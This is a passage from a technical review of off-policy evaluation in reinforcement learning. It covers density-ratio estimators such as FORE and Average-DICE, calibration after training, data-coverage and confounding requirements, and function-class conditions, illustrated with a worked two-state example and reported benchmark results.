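| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
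| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 1.375 | 0.344 |
| Limit | 8/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The error in each weight changes sign and halves with every update after the first.

### Why the updates converge

Van der Laan and Kallus measure the distance between two ratios by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the reweighted logs:

KL(ζ‖ζ̃) = E_D[ ζ · log(ζ/ζ̃) ]

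They prove that an update shrinks this divergence by at least the factor γ. Write Mζ for the distribution we get by weighting the logs with ζ and letting the environment and π take one step. After an update, the reweighted logs are a mixture of the starting distribution, with weight 1−γ, and Mζ, with weight γ. Then:

1. KL(Bζ‖Bζ̃) ≤ (1−γ) · KL(starts‖starts) + γ · KL(Mζ‖Mζ̃)
2. = γ · KL(Mζ‖Mζ̃)
3. ≤ γ · KL(ζ‖ζ̃)

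Line 1 holds because the KL divergence is jointly convex, meaning that mixing two pairs of distributions in the same proportions gives a divergence no larger than the weighted average of their divergences. Line 2 holds because a distribution has zero divergence from itself. Line 3 follows from the data-processing inequality, since passing two distributions through the same random step can't make them easier to tell apart. Because B leaves w unchanged, setting ζ̃ = w shows that every update brings the estimate closer to the true ratio.

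In the example, the divergence from the true ratio is 0.0164 after one update, 0.0038 after two and 0.0010 after three. It falls to roughly a quarter of its previous value each time, and the theorem guarantees that it at least halves.

### Fitting each update from data

An analyst can't compute Bζ directly, but the logs are enough to estimate the average of Bζ multiplied by any function h:

E_D[ (Bζ) · h ] = (1−γ) · E[ h(s_0,a_0) ] + γ · E_D[ ζ(s,a) · h(s′,a′) ]

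FORE writes the new ratio as e^h divided by its average over the logs, so it is always positive and averages one. The divergence from Bζ to this new ratio is then, apart from a constant that doesn't involve h,

log E_D[ e^{h(s,a)} ] − (1−γ) · E[ h(s_0,a_0) ] − γ · E_D[ ζ(s,a) · h(s′,a′) ]

This loss only has to be minimised, and it is convex in h. The next state appears linearly, so one next state per record is enough to avoid the double-sampling problem. Like a semi-gradient method, FORE holds one quantity fixed during each fit, in its case the old ratio at the start of the transition. The function being fitted still appears at the next state, so the equation still includes the arrivals.

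The algorithm is:

1. Draw an action a′ from π in each logged next state, and set ζ = 1 for every record.
2. Find the h that minimises the loss, using averages over the data.
3. Set the new ζ to e^h, divided by its average over the logs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times, K.

Any supervised learner that accepts a custom loss, such as boosted trees or a neural network, can do step 2. Small batches of data give biased estimates of the logarithm of an average, so Van der Laan and Kallus replace this logarithm with the minimum of b − 1 + E_D[e^{h−b}] over a single number b. This only adds another variable to minimise over, so there is still no saddle point.

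### How large FORE's error can be

With n transitions and n initial states, van der Laan and Kallus prove that the divergence of the fitted ratio from w is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most a constant times

((1+γ)/2)^K · D_0 + ε/(1−γ) + log²(en)/(1−γ)² · [ r_n² + log(1/δ)/n ]

D_0 is the initial divergence. The second term contains ε, the smallest divergence from w of any ratio in the chosen class. If the class contains the true ratio, ε is zero, even if the intermediate updates fall outside the class. In the last term, r_n² measures how flexible the class is. If h is linear in d features, r_n² is of order d·log(n)/n.

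The error in the estimated value is of the order of the square root of this bound. With enough updates and a linear class that contains the truth, the error therefore falls roughly as 1/√n, compared with N^(−1/4) in the DualDICE bound. But the constant in FORE's bound can be large, since it grows with the range of log-ratios that the class allows. The method can also need many updates. With γ = 0.99 and 10,000 records, the factor on D_0 takes about 1,840 updates to fall to 1/n.

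The proof also assumes that the true ratio is positive wherever there are data. The two-state example violates this assumption because w is zero at the "stay" pairs. No value of h makes e^h zero, and the divergence of any positive ratio from w is infinite. The exact updates in the table avoided this problem because they could set the "stay" weights to zero immediately.

Van der Laan and Kallus suggest restricting the data to the pairs the target policy visits, if these are known. In the example, we could drop the "stay" records, since the target policy never stays. The two "switch" pairs would then each make up half of the data, the correct weights would be 4/3 and 2/3, and the value would still be 1/3. It is harder to know which states a policy can reach. Van der Laan and Kallus also warn that for nearly deterministic policies, estimating the ratio may be harder than estimating the Q-function.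 For pairs missing from the logs, they propose a variant called coverage-stopped FORE.

### How FORE did in its first tests

The first test was a small chain with six upper states, one lower state and γ = 0.95, modelled on a 1995 counterexample by Baird. The lower state occurs about 16 times as often under the target policy as in the logs. Fitted Q-evaluation with a linear function diverged because each round of regression multiplied the error by 2.1, even though the linear class contained the correct value function. FORE converged to the true ratio. With FORE's weights in the Q-regression, the multiplier fell to 0.80 and fitted Q-evaluation also converged.

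A second test had one continuous state variable, one continuous action and Gaussian noise. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated value over 300 repetitions with 10,000 transitions each.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation weighted by FORE | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.319 |
| FORE | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | 0.543 |
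| Fitted Q-evaluation, unweighted | 41,800 |

FORE estimated the ratio most accurately at every sample size, but minimax weight learning gave better value estimates. A ratio estimate with less error overall can still have more error where the rewards are large. Both tests were designed to illustrate the theory, using function classes that contained the true ratio and the true Q-function but were not closed under the updates. They show that FORE can work where unweighted fitted Q-evaluation fails, but they are weaker evidence about problems where nobody knows a good class in advance.

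### Average-DICE: regression on importance weights

Another way to avoid the saddle point is to return to importance weights. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *AVG-DICE*, start from the fact that a step-level ratio is an average of trajectory weights. For n transitions from K trajectories, their estimate of d^π(s)/d^D(s) is

(1−γ) · (n/K) · average over visits to s of [ γ^t × the product of the action ratios before step t ]

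Here t is the step at which the visit happened, and n/K is the average trajectory length. In a finite problem, the estimate converges to the true state ratio as the number of trajectories grows. Multiplying this estimate by the action ratio at the current step gives the pair's weight.

With many states, most visits are to states that appear only once, so there is nothing to average. Average-DICE instead uses least squares to train a function of the state to predict the discounted product. It adds a penalty that keeps the average ratio close to one. This penalty squares an average, so the method uses the conjugate to rewrite it as a maximisation over one extra number. This leaves a small saddle point, with a single number in place of a critic network. Che and colleagues prove convergence for linear functions.

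Unlike DualDICE, the method needs whole trajectories with their time steps, as well as the probability that the behaviour policy gave to every logged action. It is therefore not behaviour-agnostic.

The curse of horizon also partly returns, because the regression targets are products of ratios. In the two-state example with a coin-flipping logger and γ = 0.5, the doubling from each "switch" cancels the discount, so the target is 1 until the first "stay" and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the target at step 20 is about 858,000 with a probability of about one in a million, and otherwise zero. Regression averages over similar states, but it can't learn much from events that almost never appear in the logs.

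Che and colleagues tested Average-DICE on classic control tasks such as Cartpole and on simulated robots, using 4,000 transitions, trajectories of 100 steps and γ = 0.95. The behaviour policies were noisier versions of the target policy. Average-DICE had the lowest error on most tasks and was comparable to the best alternative on Cartpole and Hopper. Che and colleagues report improvements over other ratio estimators of sometimes several orders of magnitude, but they show the errors only as curves on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other ratio estimators, which included BestDICE, did worse than a plain temporal-difference estimate of the Q-function.

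Part of this advantage came from tuning. Che and colleagues tuned Average-DICE for the lowest error at this dataset size, trajectory length and discount factor, but ran BestDICE with its published settings. When they changed the discount factor without retuning, Average-DICE lost its lead and did worse than the temporal-difference estimate. It also got worse on several tasks with trajectories of 200 steps. Without the normalisation penalty, it failed to learn on every task except Cartpole.

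### Repairing a ratio after training

In August 2026, van der Laan and Kallus proposed correcting the ratio after training instead of changing how it is trained. Their method, isotonic Bellman calibration, assumes that a fitted ratio may rank the pairs correctly even if its values are wrong, so it looks for a non-decreasing function that maps those values to better ones.

The target is calibration, a kind of consistency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which they forecast a 60% chance of rain. Similarly, a ratio is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives the same weight, the update B returns that weight on average. The true ratio is calibrated because B leaves it unchanged everywhere.

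The method finds the non-decreasing function by running FORE on the fitted values alone. It sorts the records by their fitted ratio, gives every record a weight of 1, and repeats two steps:

1. For each fitted value, add (1−γ) times the share of starts at that value to γ times the weighted share of arrivals, and divide by the share of logged records there. This gives the new weight.
2. Wherever a higher fitted value has received a lower weight than its neighbour, merge the two and give them their combined weight.

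Each round is quick, and the repetition can stop once the weights hardly change. Unlike ordinary FORE, the method can assign weights of zero.

Suppose a fitted ratio in the two-state example gives 0.4 to (1, stay), 0.6 to (2, stay), 1.2 to (2, switch) and 1.8 to (1, switch). Its value estimate is 0.45. The ranking is right, so no merging occurs and the updates are the same as in the FORE table. They converge to the correct weights and a value of 1/3. If the weights of the two "switch" pairs are swapped, the initial estimate rises to 0.6. Each round then merges these two pairs, and both end up with a weight of 2. The estimate improves to 0.5, but no non-decreasing function can bring it to 1/3.

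Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the average absolute error of any ratio is at most

(calibration error + refinement error) / (1−γ)

The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible transformation of the fitted values. The method reduces only the calibration error, which falls roughly as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of transitions or the number of initial states, whichever is smaller.

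An analyst can estimate a version of the calibration error on held-out logs, which partly makes up for the lack of a held-out loss. But a low calibration error doesn't mean the ratio is good. Giving every record a weight of 1 is perfectly calibrated, because the updated weights also average 1, but it only reproduces the plain average of the logs.

The experiments covered 12 combinations of dataset and target policy from D4RL, and an endless version of Cartpole with four behaviour policies. Each estimator used the same settings throughout, chosen without using the true values. The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated value before and after calibration. NeuralDICE here uses the settings that define BestDICE.

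| Estimator | D4RL before | D4RL after | Cartpole before | Cartpole after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE with a neural network | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.057 |

Across all four estimators, the average error fell from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on Cartpole. Much of the D4RL drop came from HalfCheetah with expert data, where the error fell from 20.1 to 0.18. Without it, the D4RL average falls from 1.43 to 0.76. The error fell in 11 of the 12 D4RL combinations of task and dataset, and rose for Hopper with medium-quality data.

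Some of the gain may come from averaging rather than calibration. The calibrated version took the median of ten models, each trained on nine-tenths of the trajectories, while the uncalibrated version was a single model trained on all of them.

FORE was the most accurate estimator before calibration on both benchmarks, and the only one that calibration made worse. On D4RL, its measured calibration error fell from 63.9 to 0.24, but its value error more than doubled.

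The effect of calibration also depended on how evenly the weights were spread. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. As a fraction of the data, it is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight, or 0.45 for the true weights in the two-state example. On D4RL, calibration reduced the error by 81% where this fraction was at least 0.5, and by 75% where it was between 0.1 and 0.5. Below 0.1, where a few records had most of the weight, it increased the error by 17%. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest a simpler correction with fewer degrees of freedom when coverage is limited or the calibration sample is small.

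## What must the logged data contain?

In the D4RL tests, calibration made the estimates worse when a few records carried most of the weight. Such concentrated weights are a sign that the logs contain little of what the target policy does. If the logs contain none of it, no estimator can make up for the missing data.

### Missing pairs

Coverage requires that every state-action pair the target policy visits also occurs in the data distribution. A logger who visits every state and uses every action can still fail this requirement by never taking some action in a state where the target policy takes it.

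Suppose that the logs of the two-state example don't contain the pair (2, switch), and that each of the other three pairs makes up a third of the data. The table shows three environments that differ only in what "switch" does in state 2.

| Effect of "switch" in state 2 | Value of always switching |
|---|---|
| Earns 1 and moves to state 1 (the truth) | 1/3 |
| Earns 0 and stays in state 2 | 0 |
| Earns 1 and stays in state 2 | 1/2 |

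All three environments produce the same logs, so no calculation on the logs can distinguish them. Statisticians say the value is "not identified". Collecting more logs in the same way would only add copies of the same three pairs.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An analyst who knows that the reward in state 2 is 1 for every action can rule out the second environment, which leaves values from 1/3 to 1/2. A neural network will produce a number for (2, switch) by extrapolating from the pairs in the logs, but the analyst can't use the logs to check that number.

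FORE needs slightly more coverage than defined above. Its updates start with a weight of 1 on every record, so van der Laan and Kallus require the logs to cover whatever the target policy would do one step after any logged record, including records from states the target policy would never reach.

### Rare pairs and the effective sample size

If a pair is rare but not missing, more logs do help. The question is how many an analyst needs, and the second moment of the ratio, E_D[w²], gives a rough answer. Because w averages 1 over the logs, the second moment is 1 plus the variance of w. This variance is known as the chi-squared divergence of d^π from d^D:

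χ²(d^π‖d^D) = E_D[ (w − 1)² ] = E_D[w²] − 1

It is zero when the target policy visits every pair exactly as often as that pair appears in the logs, and it is 20/9 − 1 = 11/9 in the original two-state example.

Suppose that the reward noise has the same variance σ² at every state-action pair. In a weighted average of n independent records, this noise contributes variance σ² · E_D[w²]/n. A plain average of n/E_D[w²] records from the target policy would have the same noise variance, so this number is called the effective sample size. It is 0.45n in the example.

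The next table varies how common (2, switch) is in 10,000 logged records, with the other three pairs sharing the rest equally.

| Share of (2, switch) | Expected records of it | Its weight | Second moment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | 1.33 | 2.2 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 | 12.5 | 803 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 333 | 112 | 89 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | infinite | none |

A million records would raise the effective sample size in the third row to about 8,900 but would change nothing in the last row.

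A finite dataset may not show whether a state-action pair has zero probability under the data distribution or is just rare. If a pair makes up 0.01% of the distribution, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent records contain no example of it. When a pair is missing from n independent records, the analyst can conclude only that its share is probably below about 3/n, or 0.03% here.

In practice the analyst computes the effective sample size from the fitted weights, without using the rewards. In the original example, 10,000 weighted records give a standard error of 0.0058, lower than the 0.0070 from 4,500 direct draws, because the largest weight falls on records whose reward is always zero.

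A more serious limitation is that the calculation includes only pairs in the logs. Suppose (2, switch) is missing and an estimator puts all its weight on (1, switch). The effective sample size is then a third of the records, which seems adequate, but the estimated value is zero.

### Counting only the covered part

For logs with gaps, van der Laan and Kallus propose a coverage-stopped version of FORE, which counts only the rewards earned before step T, when the target policy first reaches an uncovered pair. It estimates this partial value, V_cov, which is identifiable from the logs.

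The steps from T onwards have a total weight of (1−γ) · (γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = γ^T. The share of the discounted time that the method does count, called the covered mass, is therefore

m = 1 − E[ γ^T ]

with γ^T equal to zero if the policy never reaches an uncovered pair. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the uncounted steps contribute at least r_min · (1−m) and at most r_max · (1−m) to the value. This gives the bounds

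V_cov + r_min · (1−m) ≤ ρ(π) ≤ V_cov + r_max · (1−m)

When no reward is negative, V_cov is itself a lower bound. The reward limits must come from outside the data because the logs contain no rewards for the missing pairs.

Suppose the logs from the two-state example lack the pair (2, switch), which the policy reaches at step 1. The covered mass is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V_cov is zero because step 0 earns nothing. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's value must lie between 0 and 0.5. The true value is 1/3, but the environments in the first table attain both 0 and 0.5, so no tighter bounds are possible from the logs and the reward limits alone.

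The missing pair accounts for a third of the target policy's discounted time, but the method leaves out half of the total. The rest of the omitted time comes from later visits to (1, switch). The logs contain this pair, but how often the policy returns to it depends on where the missing pair leads.

A gap in the data widens the bounds more when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the same missing pair leaves a covered mass of 0.01, and the bounds become 0 and 0.99. Even if the policy took 100 steps to reach its first uncovered pair, the uncounted share of the mass would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

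To compute the weights, the method changes FORE's update so that it drops any starts or arrivals at uncovered pairs. In the example, the update becomes

new ζ(1, switch) = 1.5 + 0.5 · ζ(1, stay)

and both "stay" weights become zero. After two updates, ζ(1, switch) settles at 1.5. The weights then average 0.5 over the logs instead of 1, and this average is the covered mass, so an analyst can read the extent of the gap from the fitted weights.

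A large state space has too many covered pairs to list, so at every update the method trains a classifier to distinguish the logged pairs from those at which the target policy starts or arrives. It then finds regions where the starts and arrivals outweigh the logged records by more than a chosen limit. If such a region has no logged records, the method drops the arrivals there, and if it has a few, the method caps their weight at the limit.

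Van der Laan and Kallus tested this on simulated problems in which they removed coverage for some or all of the contexts, either at the start or at a state that the policy keeps returning to. With 10,000 records, the new method's median error in V_cov was 0.0067, compared with 0.315 for standard FORE and 0.124 for standard FORE with its weights capped at 20. This comparison favors the new method because it is the only one designed to estimate V_cov. With full coverage, it estimated the ratio about as accurately as standard FORE.

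### Ratios without an upper limit

In an intermediate case, the logs cover every state-action pair but the ratio has no finite upper bound. Mehrabi and Wager (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* that this happens in very simple problems when the number of states is infinite. Their example is a queue in which the target policy lets customers arrive faster than the logging policy did.

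In the standard model of a queue with one server, the long-run probability of having s customers is (1−u)·u^s, where u is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If u is 0.5 in the logs and 0.6 under the target policy, the ratio of the target probability to the logged probability is 0.8 · 1.2^s, which grows without limit as s increases. But long queues are so rare in the logs that the ratio's second moment is only 1.14, and the effective sample size is 88% of the actual sample size. If the target policy raises u to 0.8, the second moment is infinite. It is finite only if the square of the target's u is less than the logger's u.

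Mehrabi and Wager's remedy is to cap the weights in the doubly robust estimate. They replace any estimated state ratio above a limit τ with τ, and let τ grow with the length of the data. By the error formula for the doubly robust estimate, capping causes an error equal to the amount removed from the weight times the Bellman residual of Q, averaged over the logs. Capping therefore causes little error when Q is good. Without a Q, the error can be large. In the two-state example with (2, switch) at 0.1% of the logs, capping its weight at 30 would reduce the reweighted average from 0.33 to 0.03.

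How fast the error falls depends on how often extreme ratios occur. Suppose that the chance of a ratio above x shrinks like x^−(1+δ). With T logged steps and sufficiently accurate estimates of Q and the ratio, Mehrabi and Wager prove these rates for the mean squared error:

| Tail of the ratio | Cap on the weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| δ > 1 (finite second moment) | T^(1/2) or higher | 1/T |
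| δ = 1 | T^(1/2) | log(T)/T |
| δ < 1 | T^(1/(1+δ)) | T^(−2δ/(1+δ)) |

For the queue with u = 0.8, δ is about 0.47, so halving the typical error would take 8.6 times as much data instead of the usual four times. They also show that no estimator can achieve a better rate in general if all we know is how quickly the effect of the environment's past states fades and how far the two policies' action probabilities can differ.

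Their simulations show that a finite bound on the ratio may be too large to be useful. In one test, on a chain of 20 states, the ratio reaches 5^19, or about 19 trillion, in the last state. Capping gave a much lower error than the ordinary doubly robust estimate at every data size from 500 to 62,500 steps. Both estimators received the exact ratio, so the tests measure the benefit of capping but not the difficulty of learning such a ratio from data. The method also requires the logger's action probabilities, so it isn't behaviour-agnostic.

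### When the logger knew something that the logs omit

Even with perfect coverage, the estimate can be wrong if the logged actions depended on something that nobody recorded. Suppose that at each step in state 1 of the two-state example, a fair coin flip determines whether the way to state 2 is open or blocked. "Switch" works only when the way is open. The human operators who produced the logs could see whether it was open, and they chose "switch" with probability 3/4 when it was open and 1/4 when it was blocked. The target policy sees only the recorded state and always chooses "switch".

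Overall, the operators switched half the time, so they look as if they chose at random. But 3/4 of the logged switches from state 1 succeeded, because the operators mostly tried when the way was open. The target policy, which always switches, would succeed only half the time. Its value is p/(2+p), where p is the chance that a switch succeeds. The estimate from the logs is therefore 0.273, while the true value is 0.2.

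More data would only make the analyst more confident in 0.273. The same logs could have come from an environment with no hidden coin, where every switch from state 1 succeeds with probability 3/4 and 0.273 is the correct answer. Weights based on the recorded states and actions are the same in both environments, so they can't correct the error. This problem is called hidden confounding. Even with a behaviour-agnostic method, the analyst needs to know that the logger had no information beyond what was recorded. That is easier to establish for software whose inputs are all on record than for a clinician.

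### Bounds on the effect of hidden information

An analyst who cannot recover the missing information can still ask how much it could matter. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, assume that learning the hidden variable changes the odds of the logger taking an action by at most a factor of Γ ≥ 1. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. In the example, the operators' odds of switching were 3 when the way was open and 1/3 when it was blocked, compared with 1 overall, so Γ is 3.

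With Γ = 3, the probability that an operator would make any given logged switch lies between 1/4 and 3/4. To find how often switching would succeed if the policy always switched, we weight each logged switch by one over its probability, so each weight is between 4/3 and 4. The weights must average 2 because the operators switched half the time.

- For the lowest success rate, give successes a weight of 4/3 and failures a weight of 4. The totals are 3/4 · 4/3 = 1 and 1/4 · 4 = 1, so the rate is 1/2.
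- For the highest, give failures 4/3. Their total is 1/3, which leaves 5/3 for successes, so the rate is 5/6.

The value is therefore between 0.200 and 0.294. Other choices of Γ give these ranges:

| Γ | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 1.5 | 0.256 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 9 | 0.172 | 0.301 |

The range for Γ = 1.5 excludes the true value of 0.2. The logs can't show which Γ is large enough, so the analyst has to choose it using knowledge of how people made the decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, recommends trusting the estimate when the range is narrow and collecting data on the missing variable when it is wide.

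Kallus and Zhou extend this idea to long-run average rewards in environments with any finite number of states. They search over all the state ratios that agree with the logs and the limit Γ, and prove that every value in the resulting range is possible. The exact search is a hard non-convex problem, so they approximate it with gradient steps. In a small random walk where the operators appeared to act at random, the bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true value of 1.5.

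Their bounds require that past actions do not influence the hidden variable. The variable can be a fixed trait, such as a patient's socio-economic status, or a condition that changes independently at each step, such as the coin above. If actions could influence it, the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the horizon.

Later results suggest that the bounds depend heavily on how many decisions the hidden information affects. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds in applications to sepsis treatment and a trial for autistic children could still separate policies at Γ above 5 when hidden information affected a single decision, but became uninformative near Γ = 1.5 when it could affect every decision. The survey also describes a worst-case Bellman equation, which subtracts the most that a hidden variable within the limit could have added to the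 value.

### Correcting for hidden information

To get a single number instead of a range, the analyst needs a model of the hidden variable. In the example, suppose the analyst learns how the coin works and how the operators responded to it. The analyst can then infer from each switch's outcome whether the way was open or blocked, and give successful switches a weight of 4/3 and failed ones a weight of 4. These weights restore the correct success rate of 1/2. Unlike any ordinary occupancy ratio, they depend on the next state.

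*Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for cases where the recorded data give only indirect evidence of the hidden variable. One of its examples is an app that advises people with diabetes when to inject insulin. Meals and exercise affect both the timing of injections and blood glucose, but may be missing from the logs. The method starts from a model that gives the probability of each hidden condition, given the state, action and next state. It uses this model to estimate the state ratio, then chooses weights for the rewards that keep the worst-case error small over a class of possible reward functions.

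Bennett and colleagues tested the method on a three-state problem and a 10 × 10 grid. Its bias approached zero as the data grew. The other methods converged to wrong values, even though they were given guesses of the hidden variable drawn from the same model. In the main comparison the model was exactly right, which it wouldn't be in practice, but the error grew only gradually when they added noise to the model. The theory also assumes that the hidden conditions are independent from step to step. Bennett and colleagues leave a behaviour-agnostic version to future work.

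### A state that leaves out relevant history

The recorded state must also contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. Suppose "switch" works only on the first step or immediately after a "stay". If the logging policy chooses each action by coin flip, half of the switches from each state work. A method that uses only the current state then estimates the value of always switching as 0.25. The true value is 0.5, because the policy would move to state 2 on its first step and remain there.

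The usual remedy, mentioned in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is to add the relevant past steps to the state. If the state includes the previous action, the example satisfies the Markov property again and the estimate is correct. However, this requires records in their original order, so it doesn't work with shuffled transitions. It also makes coverage harder. In the example, the number of state-action pairs rises from 4 to 8, and the effective sample size falls from 40% of the data to 25%. Each further action in the state doubles the number of pairs again.

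### Starting states and changes over time

The sampled initial states must match the population on which the policy will run. In the original two-state example, taking half the starts from state 2 would give an answer of 1/2 instead of 1/3, even if every calculation were correct. The logs may start anywhere, as long as they cover the states and actions the target policy reaches from its own initial states.

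The mismatch matters less when γ is near 1 and the starting state's effect fades quickly. At γ = 0.99, the values from the two starting states are 0.4975 and 0.5025. A large γ doesn't help if the starting state has a lasting effect, as a patient's chronic illness might. Kallus and Zhou also warn that data from an unrepresentative population will overweight some groups and underweight others, and they suggest evaluating the groups that matter separately.

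*The Impact of Initial Start Distribution Mismatch on Policy Evaluation*, a bachelor's thesis by Sabău (2024), tested a neural-network DICE estimator in a 10 × 10 grid where rewards rise towards one corner. Sabău used seven distributions of starting states, with five datasets for each, and found no clear relation between the error and the size of the mismatch, measured by the KL divergence. But the estimates were about 0.99 for datasets that started next to the goal, about 0.87 for those that started far away, and around 0.93, closer to the truth, for the rest. We would expect this if the estimator took its starting states from the logs. The KL divergence can't show this pattern because it doesn't distinguish starts that are too good from starts that are too bad.

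The estimators also assume that the environment responds the same way throughout the logs and after deployment. If switches from state 1 began to fail 20% of the time after the logs ended, the value of always switching would fall from 1/3 to 0.286, and no analysis of the old logs could detect the change. An analyst can compare early and late records to look for changes that happened during logging. Pooling records from before and after a change is risky if the logging policy changed too, because the date is then a hidden variable that affects both the actions and their outcomes.

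### Records that are missing because of their outcomes

Logs can be missing some transitions. Wang and colleagues study the case where people drop out and all their later records are missing. Missingness is "ignorable" if it depends only on the recorded history, as when patients leave a trial because of side effects that the trial recorded. It is "nonignorable" if it also depends on the missing outcome. They show that, under their assumptions, standard estimates remain valid in the ignorable case but can be biased in the nonignorable one.

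The same difference appears when individual records go missing. In the version of the example where the way from state 1 is open half the time, suppose the operators now choose by coin flip, without checking whether the way is open. Complete logs would give the correct value of 0.2. If half of all switches from state 1 go unrecorded, regardless of outcome, the recorded success rate is still 1/2 and the estimate doesn't change. If half of the failed switches go unrecorded but all the successful ones are kept, the recorded success rate rises to 2/3 and the estimate to 0.25.

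For example, people mostly rate films they like, so a log of ratings may contain high scores for both comedy and horror even if most viewers dislike one of them. A recommendation policy evaluated on such a log could seem just as good if it picked between the two genres at random.

Wang and colleagues correct the bias by dividing each recorded transition's contribution by the probability that it would be recorded. In the example, each recorded failure would count twice. This probability is hard to estimate because it depends on outcomes that are missing. Earlier work on single decisions estimated it with extra variables, such as a "shadow variable", which is related to the outcome but has no separate effect on whether the record is missing. The analyst can't tell from the observed data alone whether missingness is ignorable, and has to judge this from knowledge of how the records were produced.

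Their correction estimates what the value would be if no records were missing. That is a natural thing to estimate when patients leave hospital early, but a stranger one in their sepsis example, where some trajectories end because the patient died and the correction fills in illness scores for days after the death. The alternative is to treat death as an outcome with a large negative reward. Wang and colleagues object that the size of this penalty can greatly affect the result, but the penalty at least makes the policy's value depend on how many patients survive.

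## What must the function approximators be able to represent?

Even with good coverage and unlimited data, the estimate can be wrong if the function classes the analyst chooses for the weights and critics are too small or don't suit each other. The search for a saddle point considers only functions in those classes.

### Which violations a critic can detect

FORE's update B gives a compact way to write the reward-free Lagrangian:

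L_0(Q,ζ) = E_D[ Q(s,a) · ( (Bζ)(s,a) − ζ(s,a) ) ]

The bracket is the amount by which ζ violates the flow constraint at each pair, divided by the pair's frequency in the logs. The search can detect a violation only if its average product with some critic is nonzero.

Suppose that in the two-state example every critic is a constant c. The Lagrangian is then 0.5c · (1 − E_D[ζ]), so the four flow constraints reduce to the requirement that ζ averages one. Many weights satisfy this requirement, and they can give very different estimates. Putting all the weight on state 1 gives 0, and putting it all on state 2 gives 1. The quadratic penalty ½ζ² selects the weights with the smallest average square, which are 1 everywhere. The estimate is then the plain average of the logs, 1/2 instead of 1/3. These weights satisfy the reduced requirement exactly, but they violate the original four constraints by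 −1 at (1, stay), 2 at (1, switch), −1 at (2, stay) and 0 at (2, switch). The violations average zero, so they cancel in the Lagrangian for every constant c.

As with the state-only critics, the penalty now determines the answer. Including the reward in the search, with a penalty weight of 1, changes the estimate to 0.75.

### What a correct value requires

The critics don't have to detect every violation if the analyst only wants the policy's value. By the Bellman equation, the average reward at a pair is Q^π(s,a) minus γ times the expected Q^π at the next pair. Substituting this for the reward gives

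E_D[ ζ·r ] = E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( Q^π(s,a) − γQ^π(s′,a′) ) ]

The true value is (1−γ) · E[Q^π(s_0,a_0)]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

ρ(π) − E_D[ ζ·r ] = L_0(Q^π, ζ)

So for any weights ζ, the error in the estimate equals L_0(Q^π, ζ), the violation measured with Q^π as the critic. In the example, ζ = 1 gives L_0(Q^π, ζ) = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which is the error found above.

Uehara and colleagues base their guarantee for minimax weight learning on this identity. If the critic class contains Q^π, the error can't exceed the largest violation over all critics in the class. The method picks the weights that minimize this largest violation, which can reach zero if the weight class is realizable, meaning that it contains the true ratio. The bound also holds if Q^π is a weighted average of critics in the class, because L_0 is linear in the critic.

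The same identity applies to DualDICE and BestDICE. Suppose their critics form a linear class and ζ can take any value. Minimising over Q then makes L_0(f,ζ) zero for every f in the class, so the dual estimate is correct if the class contains Q^π, whatever the penalty on ζ. The class must therefore be able to represent Q^π even when the search omits the reward and its solution for the critic is not Q^π. The state-only critics in the earlier example could not represent Q^π, which in state 1 is 1/3 for "stay" and 2/3 for "switch".

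Minimax Q-function learning has the mirror-image guarantee. For any Q,

ρ(π) − (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] = E_D[ w(s,a) · ( r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ) ]

The estimated value is correct if the candidates include Q^π and the true ratio w is one of the test weights or a weighted average of them. Jiang and Xie point out that another weight function can replace w if it gives the same average Bellman residual for every candidate Q. When these residuals are linear in some features, weights that are linear in the same features are enough.

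For finite classes, and with values on the scale of one step's reward, their version of the guarantee bounds the error of minimax Q-function learning by a constant times

W_max · R_max/(1−γ) · √( log(|F|·|W|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1−δ. W_max is the largest weight in the class, R_max is the largest reward, and |F| and |W| are the numbers of candidate functions. The error falls as 1/√n, but the bound is loose. With weights up to 10, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99, 5,000 candidates in each class and δ = 0.05, it takes about 20 million records for this expression to fall below 1, which is the whole range of possible values. A refinement that replaces W_max with its square root reduces this to about 2 million.

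With larger function classes, the error falls more slowly as the dataset grows. Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues (2021), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider neural networks that grow with the dataset. If the true functions have p derivatives and d inputs, the error falls roughly as n^(−p/(2p+d)), where n is the number of samples. With two derivatives and four inputs, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

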